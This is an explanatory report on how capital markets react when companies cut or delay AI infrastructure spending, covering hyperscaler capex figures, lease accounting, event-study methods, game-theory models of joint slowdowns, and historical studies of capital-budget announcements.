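# How capital markets react when a company voluntarily slows AI investment

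## What it means for a company to slow AI investment, and how markets show their view

A company slows its AI investment when it spends less than planned on data centers, chips and power equipment, or spends the same amount later. Accountants call spending on such long-lived assets capital expenditure, or capex. The largest builders publish forecasts of it, which investors call guidance, and update them through the year. When a forecast changes, the company's share price often moves within minutes, and the price of its debt may move too. These movements are only indirect evidence of whether a company could afford to slow down on purpose, for instance because its managers thought AI was advancing too fast to be safe. Nearly every cut so far had a commercial or accounting reason, and investors may react differently to a company that has plenty of customers and holds back anyway than to one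 that lacks customers.

### Who builds, who rents and who pays

Most AI investment passes through the hyperscalers, the largest data center builders: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and, in many counts, Oracle. They build partly for their own products and partly to rent out computing capacity, or "compute". Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are smaller companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent out access to them, sometimes to the hyperscalers. Suppliers sell the chips, memory, power equipment and construction work. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, names the six that capture much of the value of what goes inside the server racks: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and TSMC. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most capable models, and for now they use far more compute than they supply.

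These categories overlap. Google, Meta and Microsoft train their own models, and Anthropic has begun leasing data centers for its own use, with outside contractors running them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, drawing on the company's share prospectus, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it.

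That prospectus shows unusually clearly what a lab would still owe if it chose to slow. Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud companies total $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion due to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The contracts run into the 2030s, and Anthropic owes the money even if the capacity stands idle, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Other contracts are looser. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in early 2027, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations in the November version of the filing at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion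 due within 12 months of the end of September. The company's customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treats this mismatch as a threat to Anthropic's margins if demand weakens. A lab that chose to sell less would lose revenue quickly but still owe many of its payments.

### How much they spend

In September 2026, BofA Global Research expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Other totals differ, largely because they cover different companies. After the October results, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) added up the guidance of the four biggest spenders. S&P Global Ratings counts SpaceX along with the usual five, according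 to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). The research firm TrendForce adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

| Source of the count | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, from BofA | Five hyperscalers | About $795 billion | Nearly $1.08 trillion |
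| Fitzgerald, from company guidance | Four, without Oracle | $720–740 billion | Likely about $1 trillion |
| Gibson, from S&P | Five plus SpaceX | | Over $1.3 trillion |
| Telecompaper, from TrendForce | Five plus four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

By late October, Bank of America estimated cloud spending at roughly $1 trillion for 2026 and thought it could rise another 37% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of America Sees Cloud Spending Near $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). That estimate may not cover the same companies as the September one, so the $200 billion difference may not be new spending.

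The pace of AI investment is straining even very rich companies. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capex) of $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. A slowdown would leave them with more cash, which is one reason shareholders might not mind it.

### Six events that go by the name of slowdown

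The simplest kind of slowdown is a real cut, in which a company decides to build less and does not make up the difference later. Chips are the easiest thing to cut. On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, how the company would cope if the industry overbuilt. Hood answered that processors are the largest part of the spending and have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could buy them more slowly (Microsoft, 2026). Roughly two thirds of its $41 billion in capital expenditure that quarter went on short-lived equipment of this kind.

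A delay moves the same spending to a later date, but it can look like a cut in a single year's forecast. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for the calendar year by $5 billion because some rented chip capacity would arrive late. The contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expected its capital spending to speed up, according to a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026).

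Cancelled leases are harder to interpret. Hyperscalers rent many data centers from developers and sign the leases years before the buildings open, and a lease adds nothing to capex until it begins. Meta's future data center leases reached $279 billion in July 2026, up from $183 billion a quarter earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. At the end of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to techstock01's *Microsoft*, which cites the annual report. A company could cancel several billion dollars of these leases without changing its capex for the current year. It could also drop one site and sign a lease for a better one, in which case it has not slowed its investment.

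An accounting change can lower reported capex while construction continues as before. The usual cause is the treatment of leases, which is explained below.

A company can also appear to slow down by holding its spending forecast steady while rivals raise theirs. In July 2026, Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet and Meta also raised their ranges. Microsoft left its underlying plans unchanged, so it looked restrained only by comparison. A steady annual forecast can even hide a sharp rise in spending. In October, Alphabet kept its 2026 range of $195–205 billion after spending $51.4 billion in the third quarter, which by Fitzgerald's calculation left $63–73 billion for the fourth.

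A public call to slow down, like those from AI company leaders in September 2026, does not by itself change a company's orders or budget. Chuck Carlson, who runs Horizon Investment Services, told Reuters that cancelled orders and construction deals would be a problem, and that he wanted to see something concrete before concluding that a slowdown had begun.

### How a lease can change capex without changing a building

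US accounting rules sort leases into two types. A finance lease resembles buying a building in instalments, because the tenant will use up most of the building's life or pay for most of its value. An operating lease resembles ordinary rent. One test compares the length of the lease with the remaining life of the building, and many companies classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of that life.

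Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease on a new data center that it expects to last 15 years. The lease covers the building's whole life, so it is a finance lease. If the company then decides that its data centers will last 25 years, the same lease covers 60% of the building's life and becomes an operating lease, unless it meets another test for a finance lease, such as the one that compares the present value of the total rent with the value of the building.

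Microsoft made this change at the start of July 2026, raising its estimate from 15 years to 25. Because it counts finance leases in capex but not operating leases, its capex forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion, CFO Dive reported. Hood told investors that plans were otherwise unchanged. A reader comparing only the two totals could mistake the accounting change for a $15 billion cut in investment.

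A company that lowers its capex by shifting from finance leases to operating leases does not raise its free cash flow, as a capex cut normally would. Rent on an operating lease comes out of operating cash flow, whereas most of each finance lease payment counts as debt repayment, which the usual formula for free cash flow ignores. The company therefore reports lower capex now and, once the buildings open, somewhat lower free cash flow than it otherwise would have. Definitions of capex also vary between companies. Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, while Microsoft's includes finance leases, so the two are only roughly comparable.

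### Slower spending and slower models

A company can spend less on data centers without slowing the improvement of its AI models, or slow that improvement without spending less. Data centers are used to serve paying customers as well as to train models, and nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in its 2026 fiscal year came from customers other than the frontier labs. A hyperscaler that built less might turn away some of those customers without cutting its research. It might also get more out of the machines it has, as Microsoft did when it raised the throughput of Copilot, its AI assistant, fourfold between the start of the year and July 2026.

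Conversely, a lab could postpone a new model, or train a smaller one, without reducing anyone's capex. Its contracts would still oblige it to pay for the computing capacity, and it could use the spare chips to answer customers' requests. Microsoft has signed leases that begin at various dates up to its 2033 fiscal year, so cancelling one might not affect any model until long after the share price had reacted.

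Investors do not always distinguish slower AI investment from slower improvement in AI capabilities. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that chip shares fell in September because suppliers are the part of the industry most exposed to slower improvement in capabilities. That may well be right, but it assumes that slower improvement would lead AI builders to order less.

### How an event study works

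Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any one company. To remove these effects, an event study estimates the return a share would have had given the market's movement and subtracts it from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return.

Larkfield, an invented cloud company, announces on a Tuesday evening that it will spend 10% less on data centers next year. On Wednesday the market falls 0.8% and Larkfield's share price falls 1.8%.

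The researcher begins by choosing a window. Larkfield made its announcement after trading closed, so Wednesday was the first day investors could act on it. Many studies use windows of one to three days. A longer window captures slow reactions but also more unrelated news.

Next comes beta, which measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. The researcher estimates it from daily returns over, say, the year before the announcement, and stops a few weeks short of the event so that leaks do not distort it. Larkfield's beta is 1.2, so its share typically falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%. (The full formula adds a constant, which over a single day is close to zero.) The rest is subtraction:

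Expected return = 1.2 × (−0.8%) = −0.96%

Abnormal return = −1.8% − (−0.96%) = −0.84%

If Larkfield was worth $200 billion on Tuesday, the abnormal part of the fall comes to about $1.7 billion.

If Larkfield's abnormal return on ordinary days has a standard deviation of 1.5%, an abnormal return of −0.84% or worse would occur on more than a quarter of all days, so the fall could easily be chance. If a hundred unrelated companies made similar announcements and their average abnormal return was −0.84%, the standard error would shrink to 0.15% and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A large sample of ordinary companies can therefore support firmer conclusions than one large move in Microsoft's share price.

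Two problems make the market's reaction to changes in AI spending especially hard to measure. First, companies usually give capex guidance on the same call as their results, and the results may affect the price more than the guidance does. On the July call, for example, Microsoft also announced 43% growth in Azure, its cloud business. Second, the benchmark can react too. The six listed companies that Klein counts as hyperscalers were worth about $13.6 trillion in early November 2026, and they and their suppliers weigh heavily in the market index. If one company's cut leads investors to expect cuts everywhere, the index also falls, and subtracting its return removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. For an industry-wide slowdown, a benchmark of companies with little connection to AI would be safer.

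An abnormal return also measures the gap between the news and what investors already expected. If they had expected Larkfield to cut 20%, its share price might have risen on news of a 10% cut. Even an unchanged forecast can disappoint investors. A flat reaction could therefore mean that investors thought the cut harmless or that they had already expected it.

### What the price of debt adds

Shareholders own whatever is left after a company has paid everyone else, so share prices reflect hopes of growth as well as fears of failure. Lenders get at most what the company promised them, so they care mainly about whether it will pay. The credit spread is the extra yield they demand over a safe government bond. If Larkfield's ten-year bond yields 5.6% and the government's yields 4.4%, the spread is 1.2 percentage points.

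A credit default swap, or CDS, is a contract that insures a lender against the borrower's default. At a price of 1.2% a year, insuring $10 million of Larkfield's debt costs $120,000 a year. Traders often assume that lenders would lose about 60% of their money in a default, so dividing 1.2% by 0.6 gives a rough default risk of 2% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because the insurer also charges for bearing the uncertainty.

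Debt prices help show why a company's share price has fallen. If Larkfield's share price falls and its credit spread narrows, investors probably think the company has given up some growth and become safer. If the spread widens instead, they more likely see the cut as a sign of weak demand or a shortage of cash. The distinction matters most for neoclouds and other heavy borrowers, whose lenders have more to lose.

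Share and debt prices don't reflect harm to people who hold neither. If a frontier lab made a serious accident less likely by slowing down, its share price would reflect only the benefit to the company, such as fewer lawsuits or lighter regulation. An event study would not measure the benefit to everyone else.

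## What finance theory predicts when one company slows, and when all do

A cut in AI spending can change the market value of the company that makes it in four ways:

Change in value = capex saved − future cash flow lost − business lost to rivals ± what the cut reveals about demand

All four are present values, so a dollar due later counts for less than a dollar today. The examples below all use a discount rate of 10% a year, at which a dollar due in a year counts as 91 cents.

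The capex a company saves is the money it no longer spends, minus cancellation fees and anything it still owes. Anthropic would save little by leaving its cloud capacity idle, because it would still owe the minimum payments. A delay saves only the interest, so putting off $10 billion of spending for a year is worth about $0.9 billion.

A company that slows loses the future cash flow that its unbuilt data centers would have earned after running costs. It would lose cash flow even if every competitor slowed too, because some customers would buy less computing and others would never start buying it.

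Business lost to rivals is the extra loss when competitors keep building and take the customers that the company can no longer serve. Those customers may also move work they already do with the company. This term measures the first-mover penalty, the value a company loses by slowing before its rivals do, which disappears if everyone slows together.

Investors also learn about customer demand from the cut. Customers were already keen or reluctant before the announcement, so this information moves the share price without changing what the business will earn.

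A single share price movement cannot separate the four effects. Larkfield, the invented cloud company, lost $1.7 billion of market value after its announcement. Suppose the whole fall was a response to the cut, which saved $2.0 billion. Investors might have subtracted $1.8 billion for lost cash flow, $0.9 billion for business lost to rivals and $1.0 billion for bad news about demand. They might equally have subtracted $1.5 billion, $0.2 billion and $2.0 billion. Leaving out the news about demand, slowing reduced Larkfield's value by $0.7 billion in the first case and raised it by $0.3 billion in the second. The difference matters to a company that slows for safety reasons while its customers are still waiting, because its cut is not a sign of weak demand.

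### Good projects, bad projects and spare cash

The simplest theory values a project by its net present value, which is its discounted future cash flow minus its cost. Suppose Larkfield can buy $10 billion of chips that will last five years, and it discounts future income at 10% a year. If the chips would earn $2.8 billion a year, that income is worth $10.6 billion today, and cancelling the order lowers the company's value by $0.6 billion. If they would earn only $2.4 billion a year, the income is worth $9.1 billion, and cancelling raises the company's value by $0.9 billion.

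Managers who follow this rule cancel only projects that are no longer worth pursuing. Their share price may still fall, because investors learn from the cancellation that the projects have soured, but the fall doesn't mean the cut was a mistake. In *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions*, McConnell and Muscarella (1985) described a widely, though not universally, shared presumption that market forces compel managers to follow the rule.

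Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers are tempted to keep expanding a company after its good projects have run out. Running a larger company gives them more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior posts for the people below them. Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than investors do now, to mean the cash left over after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value, called "spare cash" here. A company with a lot of spare cash can waste it without having to raise money from outside. Jensen therefore expected share prices to rise when such a company unexpectedly promised to pay more to shareholders, and to fall when it kept more cash or asked investors for more.

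Jensen's main example was oil. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept spending heavily on exploration although the average return was below the cost of capital. Jensen cites an estimate that what they found was worth 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. The companies were still very profitable because their existing wells earned more than ever. In the same way, 43% growth at Microsoft's Azure shows that existing data centers are busy, but it is much weaker evidence about the return on the next one.

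Phillips, Unocal and Arco later cut their capital spending, and their shareholders gained between 20% and 35% of market value. The companies also bought back a quarter to a half of their shares, raised dividends and sold assets, so the gains cannot be credited to the spending cuts alone.

Jensen's theory of unsupervised spending makes an exception for fast-growing companies with very profitable projects and no spare cash, because they must keep going back to investors for money and so face regular scrutiny. Neoclouds must also keep raising money, whether or not their projects are profitable, and hyperscalers are moving towards that position. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares Google's 2025 cash flow of $165 billion with its planned 2026 capex of $185 billion, which Google has since raised. Jensen's theory fits a company less well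 the more it borrows to build.

### What investors read into a cut

Managers know more about their customers than outsiders do, so investors treat a spending plan as evidence of what managers know. Trueman (1986), in *The Relationship between the Level of Capital Expenditures and Firm Value*, asked whether managers could convey this knowledge through the amount they invest. A related paper, *The Role of Capital Expenditures in Signalling Firm Value*, models an entrepreneur who at first owns the whole company. In that model, the market's valuation rises with spending, and the amount spent can fully reveal the entrepreneur's private knowledge. If investors read AI budgets this way, a cut lowers the share price even when the abandoned projects were poor.

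The share price reaction to a cut should depend on what the managers' private knowledge is about. *Efficient Signalling with Dividends and Investments* (Ambarish, John and Williams, 1987) showed that share prices respond to news of a stock issue in opposite directions, depending on whether managers know more about the company's existing assets or about its new opportunities. Similarly, cutting data center spending because existing halls are half empty should alarm investors much more than cutting it because next year's site turned out to be expensive.

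Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, started from the opposite worry, that managers invest too little. In Stein's model managers care partly about today's share price, and investors forecast future earnings from current ones. Managers can therefore lift the price by dropping good projects whose costs would reduce this year's earnings. Investors know this and discount the earnings they see. But a manager who stopped doing it would look worse than the others, so the habit survives although it deceives nobody. Stein derives the return that a project must offer before such a manager accepts it:

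1 + required return = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r)

Here r is the return shareholders need, π is the share of their stock that managers expect to sell at the current price, and α is the weight investors put on this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. With r at 10%, π at 5% and α at 0.2, the result is 1.27, so managers turn down every project that returns less than 27%, although shareholders would gain from any that returned more than 10%.

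The model depends on investors being unable to see the sacrifice. Stein cites a new factory as spending they can easily identify, and concludes that managers are least likely to sacrifice investment in plant and equipment. Hyperscalers publish their capex every quarter and analysts ask about it on every call, so the model applies poorly to data centers. It applies much better to staff time and research that outsiders cannot separate from ordinary costs.

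In Bebchuk and Stole's (1993) model, managers who care about the short-term share price invest too much in long-term projects when investors can see how much a company invests but not how productive the investment is. Hyperscalers are closer to this case. A company in this position would earn more by investing less, but its share price would fall when it announced the cut.

Cutting investment can also be a sign of strength. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models companies whose share prices have dropped for reasons that may or may not last. In the model, a healthy company cuts research spending and reports higher earnings to show that its trouble is temporary. A company in lasting trouble would find this costly to imitate. Tests on companies hit by the 2003 mutual fund scandal support the model, and also suggest that the strongest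 companies don't need to cut at all. The signal is weaker for data centers, because research costs reduce earnings in the year a company pays them, while the cost of a building reduces earnings slowly, through depreciation. A hyperscaler that cut its capex would immediately report more free cash flow but hardly any more profit.

### Building early to get in before rivals

In the standard theory of investment under uncertainty, a company that can wait should often do so. It cannot undo the construction of a data center, and next year it will know more about demand, so it should build only when the expected gain is well above zero. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) showed that competition removes most of the value of waiting. If one company waits, others build and drive prices down, so companies end up investing when the net present value is close to zero.

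In Novy-Marx's *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (2009), a company adds capacity when the price of its product reaches the break-even price divided by (1 − γs), where s is its market share and γ is the percentage by which the price falls when total capacity rises by 1%. If γ is 0.5, a monopolist waits until the price is twice the break-even level, each of two equal companies builds at 33% above it, and each of five builds at 11% above it. Even at 11% above break-even, the last data center adds no profit, because the extra capacity lowers the price the company gets for everything it already has.

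If the hyperscalers compete like this, the savings from a small capex cut should nearly equal the cash flow lost. Any change in the share price would then depend mostly on business lost to rivals and on what investors learned from the cut.

In Grenadier's model, companies choose their whole investment plan at the start and cannot react if a rival deviates from its plan. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, lets them react and finds more than one outcome. When companies follow the simplest rule, building whenever the price passes a fixed level, the result is what Steg calls a "preemption trap", in which no investment earns more than its cost. With more responsive rules, each company knows that if it builds extra, its rival will too. This discourages both from building extra, so some of the value of waiting survives without any agreement between them.

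Novy-Marx also doubts that a company can shut out its rivals for good by building first. Older models reached that result by assuming that demand never grows and equipment never wears out. If demand grows or equipment wears out, companies compete again for each new round of customers. AI chips last a few years and demand has been growing fast, which suggests that a company that missed one year of building could catch up. Novy-Marx makes an exception for markets where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, and there an early lead may last. Two companies could share a monopolist's profits by holding back together, but only if each could see the other's building and respond instantly. That would be difficult for data center companies, which sign leases years before the buildings open.

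### Two companies and three cases

Two companies of equal size each plan to build data centers. All figures are in billions of dollars and show the change from the case where both build. A company that slows saves 100 in capex. If both slow, each also loses 40 of revenue after running costs, for a net gain of 60. The outcome when only one slows depends on the customers, and three sets of numbers produce three different kinds of game.

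| Case | The company that slows alone | Its rival, which builds | Each company, if both slow | Each company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | +80 | +60 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| B | −50 | +50 | +60 | Slow only if the rival will slow |
| C | +30 | +50 | +60 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

In case A, a company that slows alone loses 150 of revenue. It would have lost 40 of this even if its rivals had slowed too, and the other 110 is business it loses to them, the first-mover penalty. If its rival slows, a company gains 60 by slowing too or 80 by building. If its rival builds, it loses 50 by slowing and nothing by building. Building is better in both cases, so both companies build and end up with zero, although both could have had 60 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow would not hold unless someone could enforce it.

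In Case B, the rival gains only 50 from building alone, perhaps because it lacks the power supply or the chips to serve all the customers who leave. A company that expects its rival to slow now does better by slowing too, so the agreement would hold without enforcement, but only if the companies trusted each other. Compared with building, slowing gains a company 10 (60 instead of 50) if its rival also slows and loses it 50 if the rival builds. It should therefore slow only if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow is at least five in six.

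In case C, a company that slows alone loses 70 in revenue, only 30 of it from the first-mover penalty. Slowing pays even if the rival carries on. The rival gains more than it takes from the slowing company, because less new capacity keeps prices up for everyone. Neither company needs the other's cooperation, and they probably haven't slowed already because managers don't know they are in case C, or don't want to.

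The numbers are based on the assumption that a joint slowdown is profitable, which is true only if much of the planned construction would serve customers who would otherwise have bought from the other company. If each data center served new customers at a healthy profit, both companies would lose by slowing together. The suppliers lose in every case, because most of the money the builders save would have gone to them.

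Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find three similar cases, but the reason for slowing is quite different. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable, as in case B. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable. Development costs nothing in this model, so the whole benefit of restraint comes from avoiding disaster, whereas in the example above it comes from saving capex. Holding back together is harder when companies can hide their progress for a time.

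*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that each prefer to stop if and only if the other stops. If they have little trust in each other, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself.

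At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit both case A and case B, since each company prefers a joint slowdown to a race in both. The cases differ in whether a company would cheat once its rival had slowed, and Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he had something like case A in mind.

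*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that even an enormous danger may not stop a race. If a disaster would hurt both companies equally, whichever of them caused it, the loss appears on both sides when each company compares building with slowing, so it cancels out. If case A also includes an expected disaster loss of 40 for each company, which they avoid only if both slow, then slowing together is worth 100 to each. That is more than the 80 from building alone, so case A turns into case B. But a company whose rival is certain to build still loses 50 by slowing. Tan's result describes a race in which each company takes the other's speed as given, so a larger disaster doesn't change either company's choice.

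### Which share price moves would fit each case

If a company's share price falls and its rival's rises after the company alone cuts AI investment, the two are in case A or case B. The cases differ in whether the rival gains more from building alone than from a joint slowdown, so a single cut can't show which one applies. Telling them apart requires comparing the rival's gain in dollars after a lone cut with its gain after believable news that everyone was slowing. A larger gain from the lone cut points to case A. If both share prices rise after a lone cut, the companies are probably in case C.

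Investors' expectations about the rival's response can make these cases hard to tell apart. Suppose the companies are in case B and investors think there is a 70% chance that the rival will follow. The value of the company that slows then rises by 27 on the announcement, which looks like case C. The difference appears only if the rival later says it will keep building, which turns the gain of 27 into a loss of 50.

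Bad news about demand can make it hard to tell which case applies, too. If a cut in case C also convinces investors that each company will earn 100 less than they thought, the slowing company's value falls by 70 and its rival's by 50. The rival's share price helps, because business moving from one company to another should push the two prices in opposite directions, while weak demand pushes both down. Suppliers' shares should fall in every case, so they help little in telling the cases apart. But if suppliers lose far more than the slowing company's orders are worth, investors probably expect other builders to cut as well.

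All these movements would be small. The six hyperscalers in Klein's count are worth about $2.3 trillion each on average, so a loss of $50 billion is roughly 2% of the average company's value. A large technology company can lose that much on a day with no news about the company.

### A payback test for defensive spending

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, call the cloud companies' capex "partly defensive", because a company that stops investing may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. They add that defensive spending can still destroy value, and offer a simple condition for whether AI investment pays:

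AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital

Under this test, each year's revenue must cover wear on the equipment, power, staff, and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Wang and Chen do not put numbers into it.

The condition should include depreciation on all equipment in use, because counting only one year's purchases understates the revenue a company needs. Suppose a company has spent $100 billion a year for five years on equipment that lasts five years. Its running costs are $40 billion a year, and its equipment is worth $300 billion after depreciation. The condition requires $90 billion of annual revenue: $20 billion for depreciation, $40 billion for running costs and $30 billion for the return on the equipment. But depreciation on all five years' purchases is $100 billion a year, so the company needs $170 billion. With AI revenue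 of $120 billion, it would meet the condition but fall $50 billion a year short of what its investors require.

The assumed useful life is another weak point. The $10 billion of chips in the earlier example must earn $2.6 billion a year to break even if they last five years, and $4.0 billion if they last three. Buildings last much longer, 25 years by Microsoft's new estimate, so they need a separate figure. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, finds that equipment delivered in 2027 pays off under every set of prices it considers, while equipment delivered in 2026 or in 2028–2029 falls far short under one set. If that is right, a company that postponed an order from 2026 to 2027 might gain from the delay itself.

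The cost of capital can also change. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) warns that companies that fail to earn more from each dollar of equipment will pay more for capital. It also says returns should rise faster than the cost of capital, but this is the wrong test, because a company creates value only when its return exceeds that cost. A company whose return rises from 5% to 8% while its cost of capital rises from 9% to 10% passes the test and still destroys value.

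The condition's most serious gap is that it counts revenue from AI but leaves out the older revenue that defensive spending protects. Suppose AI revenue is $150 billion against the $170 billion required, so the company falls $20 billion short. Building is still the right choice if stopping would drive away existing cloud customers who bring in $50 billion of profit a year.

That $50 billion is at risk only while rivals are building. If they all stopped, customers would have nowhere better to go, and the same data centers would again fall $20 billion short. Each company can therefore have good reason to build even when the companies as a group would be better off if none did, as in case A. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI companies to students who study ever longer to outrank one another. In practice,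 nobody outside the company can see how much revenue its spending protects, and managers who like building have reason to overstate it.

### Why a price rise need not mean that investors approve of caution

In case C, a company gains $30 billion by slowing alone, because it had planned to spend $100 billion to earn $70 billion. The gain is the same whether its managers feared an AI disaster or had ordered too many chips, so the share price rises and shareholders can welcome the slowdown without having an opinion about safety.

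Share prices leave out harm to outsiders, so caution raises them only where it reduces the company's own costs. Even the losses shareholders would bear in a shared disaster may give them little reason to value caution, because one company's restraint may hardly change the odds while its rivals carry on. Tan proposes making developers legally liable for enough of the damage to give shareholders their own reason to value safety.

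Past cuts also come from an unrepresentative group of companies. Managers usually cut investment when they doubt that their projects will be profitable, and those companies lose least by cutting. Reactions to such cuts therefore understate what slowing would cost a company with profitable projects and a queue of customers. They can also overstate the cost, because investors often read a commercial cut as a sign that customers are scarce, while a company that slowed for safety would have no such news to give. Investors might doubt that safety was the reason, since a company with weak sales could use the same explanation. A long list of signed customer contracts would make the claim more credible.

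The best evidence that investors valued restraint would be a rise in a company's share price after it cut AI investment while it was turning away paying customers. Overbuilding could not explain that rise, but investors' hope that rivals would also cut still might.

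## Event studies of spending announcements in ordinary companies

When an ordinary company says it will spend less on plant and equipment, its share price usually falls. In two American samples of such cuts, the average falls over two days were 0.8% and 1.7%. Some companies' shares rose instead, and much of the research is about how they differed from the rest. Most of the announcements date from the 1970s to the 1990s, when the heavy spenders included oil refiners, steelmakers and car companies. Managers were almost certainly cutting for commercial reasons, so the falls also reflect whatever investors concluded about the companies' sales.

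### 658 capital budgets

McConnell and Muscarella collected 658 announcements of company-wide capital budgets, made by 357 companies from 1975 to 1981. The figure of 658 corporations in the paper's abstract is actually the number of announcements. They read every entry for every company on the New York and American stock exchanges in the annual index of the *Wall Street Journal*, and also used trade papers and other periodicals. They left out single projects, multi-year budgets and budgets that included money for acquisitions.

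The researchers assumed that investors expected each budget to match the previous year's spending, so any difference counted as news. Halliburton, an oil services company, set its 1977 budget at $262 million after spending $315 million in 1976, so they counted it as a cut. This rule is crude, and the budgets it misclassifies probably make the measured reactions smaller than the true ones.

They then measured share returns over two days, the day before the announcement appeared in print and the day it appeared, and compared them with the same companies' average two-day returns in the surrounding months. Subtracting the market's movement instead gave nearly identical results.

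| Announcement | Number | Two-day return | Usual two-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial companies, all increases | 427 | +1.21% | +0.19% |
| Industrial companies, all cuts | 120 | −1.52% | +0.16% |
| Cuts from the previous year's budget | 87 | −1.64% | +0.21% |
| Cuts to the current year's budget | 33 | −1.19% | +0.04% |
| Utilities, all increases | 83 | −0.09% | +0.15% |
| Utilities, all cuts | 28 | −0.13% | +0.16% |

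Industrial companies that cut their budgets did 1.68 percentage points worse than usual. Their share prices rose in only 21% of cases, compared with 44% of ordinary two-day periods. The 33 cuts to a current budget most closely resemble a hyperscaler lowering its forecast partway through the year, but they are also the weakest evidence. Share prices fell on average after these cuts, but a third rose, which is not clearly different from the usual 41%.

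More than a third of the industrial announcements came out on the same day as other company news, such as earnings or a dividend. The remaining 76 cuts show a slightly larger fall of 1.75%, so other news doesn't account for the result.

Utilities were a test of the theory. Regulators set utilities' prices to give them only about the return investors require, so building or cancelling a power station does not change a utility's value. Their share prices barely moved when they announced spending changes, as the theory predicted. McConnell and Muscarella also used this result to argue against a rival explanation, that investors treat a budget as news about how existing operations are doing. If that were so, they reasoned, utility budgets should have moved share prices too.

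That argument is weaker than it looks because a regulator that adjusts prices to protect a utility's return also shields the utility from much of the harm of weak sales. Investors therefore learn less about future profits from a utility's budget than from a steelmaker's. The industrial companies' share prices could still have fallen because of lost projects, bad news about sales, or both, and only the lost projects would apply to a company that slowed for safety reasons.

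Oil and gas exploration was the exception to the pattern. In the 84 cases where a company raised a budget meant mainly for exploration and development, its share price fell by 0.55% on average. In the nine cases where a company cut one, the price rose by an average of 1.49%, although nine cases are too few to rule out chance. This fits Jensen's account of oil companies that kept drilling after it had stopped being profitable. McConnell and Muscarella also mention the less damning possibility that investors take a bigger drilling budget as a sign that the company's reserves are smaller, or more expensive to develop, than they had thought.

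### Which companies gain from cutting

Shenoy and Vafeas, in *An empirical investigation of capital expenditure announcements*, found a smaller average fall. They studied 351 announcements from the *Wall Street Journal*, excluding any that coincided with other news about the company. The 96 cuts averaged 24% of the previous year's spending and lowered share prices by an average of 0.79% over two days, after adjusting for market movements. The 255 increases raised share prices by an average of 0.21%, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

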